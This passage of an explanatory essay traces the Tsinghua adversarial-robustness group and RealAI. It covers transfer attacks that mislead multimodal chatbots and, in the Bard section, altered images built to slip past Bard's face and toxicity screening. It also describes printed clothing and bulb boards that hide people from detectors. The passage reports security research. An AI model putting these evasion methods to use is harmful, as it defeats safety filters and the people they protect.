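A chatbot of this kind usually has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers that the language model can use. The team attacked publicly available encoders, changing each photograph so that the encoders would represent it differently. These images misled Bard 22% of the time, and Bard declined to answer for another 5%. With unaltered photographs, Bard made no errors by the team's count and declined 1%. A second method attacked complete open models, including both the encoder and the language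 model, by changing photographs to alter the text the models produced. It misled Bard only 10% of the time.

The team then tried its images on other products. *Attack Bard* (2023), the project's code repository, gives these results, including one for OpenAI's GPT-4V that the team added in October:

| Product | Company | Wrong descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE Bot | Baidu | 86% |
| GPT-4V | OpenAI | 45% |
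| Bing Chat | Microsoft | 26% |
| Bard | Google | 22% |

Chance may well explain the gap between Bard and Bing Chat, but not the larger gap between ERNIE Bot and the others. The released set of altered images has "200" in its name, and if the rates come from 200 images, the rates for Bard and Bing Chat each have a margin of error of about six points.

The image set's name includes "cwa", for the Common Weakness Attack, which grew out of the group's work on ensembles and momentum. This technical link to 2017 is much firmer than any in the Tencent test or the published account of the phone demonstration.

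The team's work on Bard's safeguards was more relevant to security than wrong descriptions of harmless photographs, which are a minor security problem in themselves. Bard screened uploaded images for faces and toxic content, and the researchers designed attacks to evade both checks. They got past the toxicity check 36% of the time.

Press coverage made the findings sound more alarming. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists' attack on ChatGPT shows how criminals can use weak spots*, the researchers said criminals could exploit such flaws to produce harmful content, but their paper didn't explain how. The Decoder opened by saying the study showed how easy it was to bypass safety mechanisms, though it also reported that Bard did better than its rivals.

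### Have newer models become harder to fool?

The 2023 rates are for products that newer models have since replaced. Researchers have also moved on from causing any wrong description to the harder task of trying to make a chatbot describe a different picture of their choosing, much like the targeted track in 2017.

Attacks on commercial models often succeed. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success on 69.2% of attempts against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7, so the newer model was no safer against this attack. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that consistently outperforms earlier ones on both open and commercial models. It matches small regions of the altered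 image to regions of a picture the attacker has chosen, and varies the brightness and colour balance while it searches.

Success rates like these depend heavily on how strictly researchers judge the answer. Suppose the chosen picture shows a brown dog running on a beach, and the chatbot describes "an animal near water". Only a lenient judge would call that a success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes results at a strict threshold, a similarity score of at least 0.9. At that threshold, its own attack succeeds on only 3.3% of attempts against GPT-5.2, 3.8% against GPT-5.4 and 12.1% against Claude Opus 4.6. Reasoning before answering didn't protect Claude Opus 4.6, as the success rate against it rose to 15.0%.

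The paper on M-Attack, an older attack cited in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026), claims in its title a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Against newer models and at the strict threshold, M-Attack succeeded between 0.3% and 3.1% of the time. Better models may explain part of that drop, and the stricter definition probably explains much of it.

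There is some evidence that commercial models have become more robust. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) compared small OpenAI models from two generations and found the GPT-5 versions more robust than the GPT-4.1 versions. Its test differed from the earlier ones because it altered the text as well as the image and asked each model whether the two matched. These results don't show whether a 2026 chatbot would do better than Bard did on the 2023 test, but they do show that transfer attacks still worked on commercial models in 2026 and that attackers could often make a model give an answer they had chosen, as well as a wrong one.

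### What RealAI sells now

RealAI has expanded well beyond its demonstrations. In mid-2024 it released RealBelieve, a tool that checks text, images, audio and video for AI-generated content. RealBelieve can examine faces during a video call or warn users as they browse the web, whereas earlier products required users to upload a file. TMTPost calls it the world's first product to do this in real time but cites no independent comparison.

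The group had already worked on fake faces. Xiao and Dong were on the team that won GeekPwn's DeepFake competition in October 2020, and Dong and Zhu co-wrote a 2022 paper on detecting face forgeries. If any contest led towards RealBelieve, it was more likely the 2020 one than the 2017 one.

In a May 2025 recruitment notice, RealAI described its business as AI security and large language models for particular industries. It said it was building a "security base" for large models and claimed several hundred customers, including government ministries and state-owned companies, up from over 100 a year earlier. The notice also advertised for computer-vision engineers to work on generating and detecting AI content. Craft's profile of the company also lists financial risk control and the management of industrial equipment, which have little to do with adversarial examples.

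RealAI's finances are less clear. In April 2024, Notrice reported in *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing* that the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund had joined a new round. RealAI said it would use the money for security products and for selling "secure and controllable" large models. Craft, a company database, values RealAI at 2 billion yuan as of July 2021, but such databases are often unreliable. Neither source gives the share of RealAI's income that comes from testing.

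### Publicising flaws and selling protection

After the phone demonstration, RealAI recommended that face-recognition apps add modules to detect adversarial examples. The recommendation was reasonable, but RealAI sold a similar product, its "AI firewall", and stood to gain when people worried about attacks.

RealAI also helped write the AI security framework of December 2020, which came out the month before Kang's report on the glasses. China's industry ministry oversaw the work, and the framework was meant to guide companies in choosing security measures. RealAI therefore helped advise companies on buying the kind of thing it sold. Tencent and Baidu also contributed, but they had a different interest because they make AI products that others test. Official drafting groups commonly include companies with a stake in the result, because those companies have much of the expertise.

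The faults can be real despite the conflict of interest. If a stranger wearing printed glasses unlocked a phone, the phone had a fault, regardless of who funded the test. Phone makers also have little reason to publicise such failures. Other testers have found similar weaknesses in different products. Drygiel (2021), in *Before you implement Face Recognition to your app*, reports fooling face-recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. The article appeared on a security firm's blog, so it has some of the same bias, but most of the many university studies of chatbots don't.

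The bias is more likely to affect which results a company publishes and how it presents them. Unlocking 19 of 20 phones makes a good headline, but a firm that had unlocked only 3 might not have published the result. I therefore accept that RealAI unlocked at least some ordinary phones, but I wouldn't use its figure to estimate how many phones on sale were vulnerable or how easily a thief could repeat the attack.

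The Bard study deserves more trust than the phone demonstration, even though Dong and Zhu have ties to RealAI. The team published its code and altered images, so anyone could test them on the same chatbots while they were still running. It also published a result that made Google look better than its rivals. RealAI kept its algorithm private and warned that a malicious release would make such break-ins much easier. That risk is a good reason to keep the pattern-making software from the public, but the company could still have lent the glasses to an independent laboratory.

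## Would the programme have taken this direction without the wins?

RealAI and the benchmarks came after the 2017 wins, but Zhu's group had started working on adversarial examples earlier. Two papers by its students were online before the contest's final round, and they contain several ideas the group later became known for. The group would probably have worked on robustness without the wins, but it is harder to tell whether it would have put so much effort into attacks.

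### What was the group already doing?

Pang, Du and colleagues presented Pang's reversed-label method at a conference in 2018, but they had first posted their paper on it, *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), in June 2017, about a month after the organisers announced the contest. A month is very little time to invent, test and write up a new training method, so the project had probably begun before the announcement.

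If there are L possible labels, the correct one is y and the network gives label i the probability Fᵢ, training minimises

−1/(L − 1) × Σ(i ≠ y) log Fᵢ(x)

Suppose the labels are dog, cat and truck, and the trained network gives a photograph of a dog scores of −5, 2 and 2. Flipping the signs makes them 5, −2 and −2, which gives "dog" a probability of 99.8% and splits the rest equally between the other two. A detector then checks how close the image's internal features are to those of training images with the same label. If the features are too far away, the system returns "not sure".

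The team tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with an attack that produces very confident errors, using random pairs of one adversarial and one normal image. The detector scored the adversarial image as more suspicious in 75% of pairs after ordinary training and in 92% after training with reversed labels.

The team also tried an attacker who designs images to get past the detector. Reversed labels forced this attacker to make changes about three times as large, typically 3.9 instead of 1.3 per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. Pang and colleagues say people can see noise of this size, but it is well below the limit of 8 used in many later CIFAR-10 tests. Reversed labels also didn't stop the attack. The detector rated 88% of these images as more typical than half of its own training images.

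These figures come from a November 2018 revision that cites the MI-FGSM paper, so the team may have run some of the tests after the contest. The idea of reversing the labels is presumably older.

*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2017) went online in August 2017, while the contest was running. It examined what individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, respond to. Earlier researchers had found neurons that seemed to recognise objects or parts of objects. Dong and colleagues made ten adversarial images for each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and looked at which ones activated the same neurons. One neuron seemed to detect birds' heads in ordinary photographs. Among the adversarial images, it responded to many different objects, most of which the network mislabelled as birds, but not to altered photographs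 of real birds. The researchers concluded that such neurons follow the label the network is about to give rather than what is in the picture.

They made the images by attacking three networks at once:

min over x′ of λ · d(x, x′) + J₁(x′, y*) + J₂(x′, y*) + J₃(x′, y*)

Here d is the overall size of the change, λ sets how much that size counts, y* is the wrong label they wanted, and each J is one network's loss. Like Liu and colleagues, they used several networks to improve transfer. They solved the problem with Adam, a standard training algorithm that keeps a running average of earlier gradients. So Dong was already using an ensemble and a form of momentum about two months before the MI-FGSM paper, although the August paper doesn't discuss momentum.

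The August paper also contains an idea that resembles HGD. To make neurons respond to the real contents of a picture, the team retrained each network with the loss

α · J(x, y) + (1 − α) · J(x′, y) + β · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖²

where φ is the output of the last convolutional layer, and α and β set how much each part counts. The last part pushes the network to represent a photograph and its altered version in the same way. HGD's feature-guided version compares outputs at the same layer, but it trains a denoiser and leaves the classifier alone. Dong worked on both papers, so it is plausible that he brought the idea to HGD.

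The method also had a weakness like HGD's. Retraining raised VGG-16's accuracy on the 500,000 adversarial images from 0.3% to 45.7%, but the team had built those images using the networks before retraining. Under FGSM with a budget of only 5, the retrained network classified 10.2% of images correctly. Retraining also lowered its accuracy on clean photographs from 68.2% to 62.8%.

The August paper is weaker evidence of an independent start than the June one, because the contest had been open for more than a month by then. But the team had made half a million images, retrained three networks and asked five volunteers to compare 2,000 pairs of neurons each. That much work suggests the project began before the contest.

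Both papers use attacks as a tool, either to test a detector or to understand a network. Neither deals with query attacks or commercial services, and neither ranks other people's defences. MI-FGSM was Dong's first paper mainly about a new attack, and its origin in the contest is documented.

### Did the contest decide Dong's career?

The publication list on Dong's Tsinghua University page shows a sharp change after 2017. Judging by their titles, his six papers from 2016 and 2017 cover crowd scenes, network compression, interpretability and other subjects, but none is about adversarial examples. At least 14 of his 19 papers from 2018 to 2020 are about adversarial examples. The contests contributed directly to this change, since four of the five from 2018 describe a contest or methods from one.

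The list leaves out the August 2017 preprint, which makes the change look more sudden than it was. Dong also didn't drop interpretability at once. Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) wrote a short version of the August paper under the same title, with healthcare as an example of where users need to understand a network's decisions.

Dong started his PhD in September 2017, and new students usually choose a topic around then anyway. The contest may have led him to choose adversarial robustness, but his publication list would look much the same if he had chosen it that spring, before the contest.

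Entering the contest may also have mattered more than winning it. The team developed its attack to compete, and would still have had the method and the code if it had finished second, as it very nearly did in the non-targeted track. First place could mainly add recognition. In November 2018 Dong was one of three PhD students in China to receive an award for computer-vision research. The MI-FGSM paper won a student paper award in April 2019, and that December Dong and Pang received a scholarship for their research on adversarial robustness. Such awards can make it easier to stay with a subject, but Dong's page links them to papers and research without mentioning the contest.

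Dong was already entering contests before the 2017 win, though the win may have strengthened the habit. In 2016 he was on a team that came second in the KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, with a system for predicting paper acceptances. In October 2019 his team won two more GeekPwn events, one of them for adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that fool a classifier.

He has stayed at Tsinghua, where he became an assistant professor at the College of AI in February 2025. His faculty profile, Tsinghua University's *Yinpeng DONG*, lists the momentum attack first among his main works and credits it with more than 3,600 citations. The profile, which is promotional, also claims without citing a source that OpenAI used the attack to test its o1 model. It presents his career under the headings of attacks, defences and benchmarks, and doesn't mention the 2017 contest. His current interests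 include the safety and alignment of large models.

### What happened to the other team members?

Pang's June 2017 paper, which came out before anyone had won the contest, was about detecting adversarial images. He returned to the subject in a talk in about 2021 and in a 2022 paper of which he is first author, *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*.

Pang never mentions his own 2017 win in his slides, although he describes TRADES as a contest winner. This omission means little in a technical talk, but neither the slides nor Dong's profile gives the win as a reason for the later research.

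Liao and Liang appear on none of Dong's listed papers after 2018. They may well have kept working on robustness with other people, but they were not part of Dong's later work on attacks and benchmarks. The programme continued mainly through Zhu's students.

### From small perturbations to printed clothes

Hu Xiaolin shared the win, but his group's best-known later attacks look very different from the competition work. In these attacks, a person wears or carries a pattern to hide from software that detects people in images or video. The attacks have no perturbation budget, because anyone can see the pattern.

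In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked detectors that use heat cameras. They first designed a pattern pixel by pixel, which worked well on a computer but was too detailed to build. An attacker can't print a heat image, so they turned to small light bulbs. A single bulb's heat image closely matched a bell-shaped curve:

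brightness at (a, b) = s · exp( −[(a − p)² + (b − q)²] / 2σ² )

The bulb fixes the height s and width σ, so the team only had to choose each bulb's position (p, q). This reduced the number of values to optimise by a factor of nearly 1,000. The team put 22 bulbs on a square of cardboard 35 centimetres wide, for less than $5.

It tested the board in 20 short videos. Average precision, which counts both missed people and false alarms, fell by 34.5% when people carried the board. A blank board of the same size lowered it by 14.9%, so more than two-fifths of the effect came from simply holding up a board. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), an outside survey, calls this the first attempt to attack thermal person detectors in the real world.

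The group then worked on clothing. Other researchers had printed adversarial patches on T-shirts, but these worked badly when the wearer turned and the camera saw only part of the patch. Covering the cloth with copies of the patch didn't fix this. An intact patch reduced one detector's average precision to 0.35, but pieces cut at random from cloth covered with the same patch reduced it only to 0.83.

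Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, designed a pattern to work whichever part of it the camera captured. They treated its left edge as joined to its right and its top as joined to its bottom, and optimised randomly chosen pieces of it. Random pieces of this pattern reduced average precision to 0.36, almost as low as the intact patch did.

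They printed the pattern on polyester, had a tailor make clothes from it and filmed three people turning slowly in front of a camera two metres away. The table gives the share of images in which the detector missed the wearer, averaged over several confidence settings:

| Clothing | Wearer missed |
|---|---|
| Random colours | 9% |
| Skirt | 29% |
| T-shirt | 77% |
| Dress | 89% |

Larger clothes worked better because they showed the camera more of the pattern. The clothes were less effective from the side and at a distance. Hu and colleagues also say the patterns did not transfer very well between detectors.

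*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested defences against adversarial patches. One defence worked well against patches of the usual size, but it no longer helped when the team made the patches 1.5 times as wide and designed them with that defence in mind. The team then printed a shirt and trousers with a pattern designed to fool several defended detectors at once. An undefended detector missed the wearer in 96% of images, and each of nine defended versions did so in about 65% or more. The test used only two wearers, both between 178 and 188 centimetres tall, so the exact rates may not hold for other people.

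### Why did the same win lead to different work?

Hu's later papers share some methods with the contest entries, such as building attacks on several models. A bulb pattern that Zhu and colleagues designed on one detector reduced the average precision of another, Cascade R-CNN, by 11.6% in a computer test, while a pattern designed on three detectors reduced it by 35.3%. But building attacks this way was already common practice, and the bulb paper cites MI-FGSM only as background. The 2022 clothing paper lists HGD among defences that "have improved the security level of our community", although the critics had reduced its accuracy to zero four years earlier.

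The bulb paper says the work was motivated by the spread of infrared cameras in night security, driving and temperature checks during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that almost nobody had tested attacks on them. It builds on a printed patch that Thys and colleagues used against person detectors in 2019. The paper came out more than three years after the contest, and Hu was its only author from the winning team. The evidence therefore doesn't support a direct link between the win and these physical attacks, though the win may have encouraged Hu to stay in the field.

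The makeup of each group is a more plausible explanation. Zhu Xiaopei, first author of the bulb paper, was in Tsinghua's microelectronics department, a natural background for designing a circuit board. In Zhu Jun's group, Dong and Pang continued with the digital attacks and defences they had worked on since 2017.

Funding explains the difference less well. A joint fund of Tsinghua and Toyota supported the 2022 clothing research, and a carmaker has an interest in detecting pedestrians. But the 2021 bulb paper doesn't list that fund. It does list a grant from China's national science foundation that helped pay for both groups' research, including Pang's work on detection.

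The two agendas also overlap. Dong's list includes physical attacks on face recognition and other systems, and he and Hu both worked on a 2024 paper, *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*. But the two groups pursued rather different lines of research after the same victory, so it evidently didn't determine what each would do next. It could have helped keep both of them working on adversarial examples.

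### What did other high-placed teams do?

Cihang Xie, who worked on the runner-up's defence, also stayed in robustness research. He later developed the diverse inputs attack, and Pang's slides cite a 2020 finding by Xie and colleagues about a network component that can improve adversarial training. His example shows that a researcher didn't need first place to continue in the field.

Preferred Networks, whose team came fourth in the non-targeted track, described different motives. Its entry began as a "20% project", done in working time that staff could spend on their own ideas. Towards the end, the team was spending almost all its working hours on the contest, and it trained its attack on 128 graphics processors. The team said it valued contests mainly as practice, because tuning a system for accuracy and speed helps with other company projects. The company's staff had also entered contests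 on warehouse robots and drug discovery.

The post mentions no plan for further work on adversarial examples. It is an early account and doesn't show what the team did later, but it suggests that the company saw the contest as one of many technical challenges. Zhu's group already had students working on the subject, which may be why it got more lasting use out of its entry than the company did.

These comparisons can't settle what would have happened without the wins, because there are only a few teams and they differed in much more than their rank. For example, a university group needs thesis topics, while a company has products to build.

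### Did the field, funders or the state set the direction?

The growth of the field is probably the strongest rival explanation. Pang's slides include a count from Nicholas Carlini's list of adversarial-example papers, which by about 2021 contained 961 with "attack" in the title and 332 with "defense" or "defend". The slides also show attacks on text, audio and other kinds of data. The count isn't broken down by year, so it doesn't show how fast the field grew after 2017, but a group already working on a subject this large had plenty of reasons to continue.

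However, the field's growth and the contest are partly connected. Google Brain held the contest partly to speed up research in the field, and many later papers used MI-FGSM, so the Tsinghua team contributed to the growth that might otherwise explain its own later work.

Pang's detection paper acknowledges support from NVIDIA, Intel, Siemens and several Chinese public funds. Dong was an intern in NVIDIA's programme for university AI laboratories from 2017 to 2020, and he worked with Li Jianguo at Intel Labs China in 2017.

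Intel is less likely to have steered the group towards attacks. Dong's 2017 paper with Li was about compressing networks by using less precise numbers. Li is a co-author of the published MI-FGSM paper, but apparently joined after an early version, *Discovering Adversarial Examples with Momentum*. Preferred Networks cites that version, and its five authors were all members of the contest team. NVIDIA's support may have helped with the heavy computing that attacks need, but there is no sign that the company chose the subject.

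State funding also helped make the research possible. Pang's paper credits China's national research and development programme, the national science foundation and a Beijing fund. The foundation supports many kinds of research and funded both Zhu's and Hu's groups, so its support doesn't explain why Zhu's group concentrated on digital attacks and benchmarks.

Government interest in AI security may have mattered more for RealAI, which helped write the 2020 security framework and later listed ministries among its customers. Policy could have encouraged the company to turn research into products, but the framework came more than three years after the group's first papers on adversarial examples, so it can't explain why that research began.
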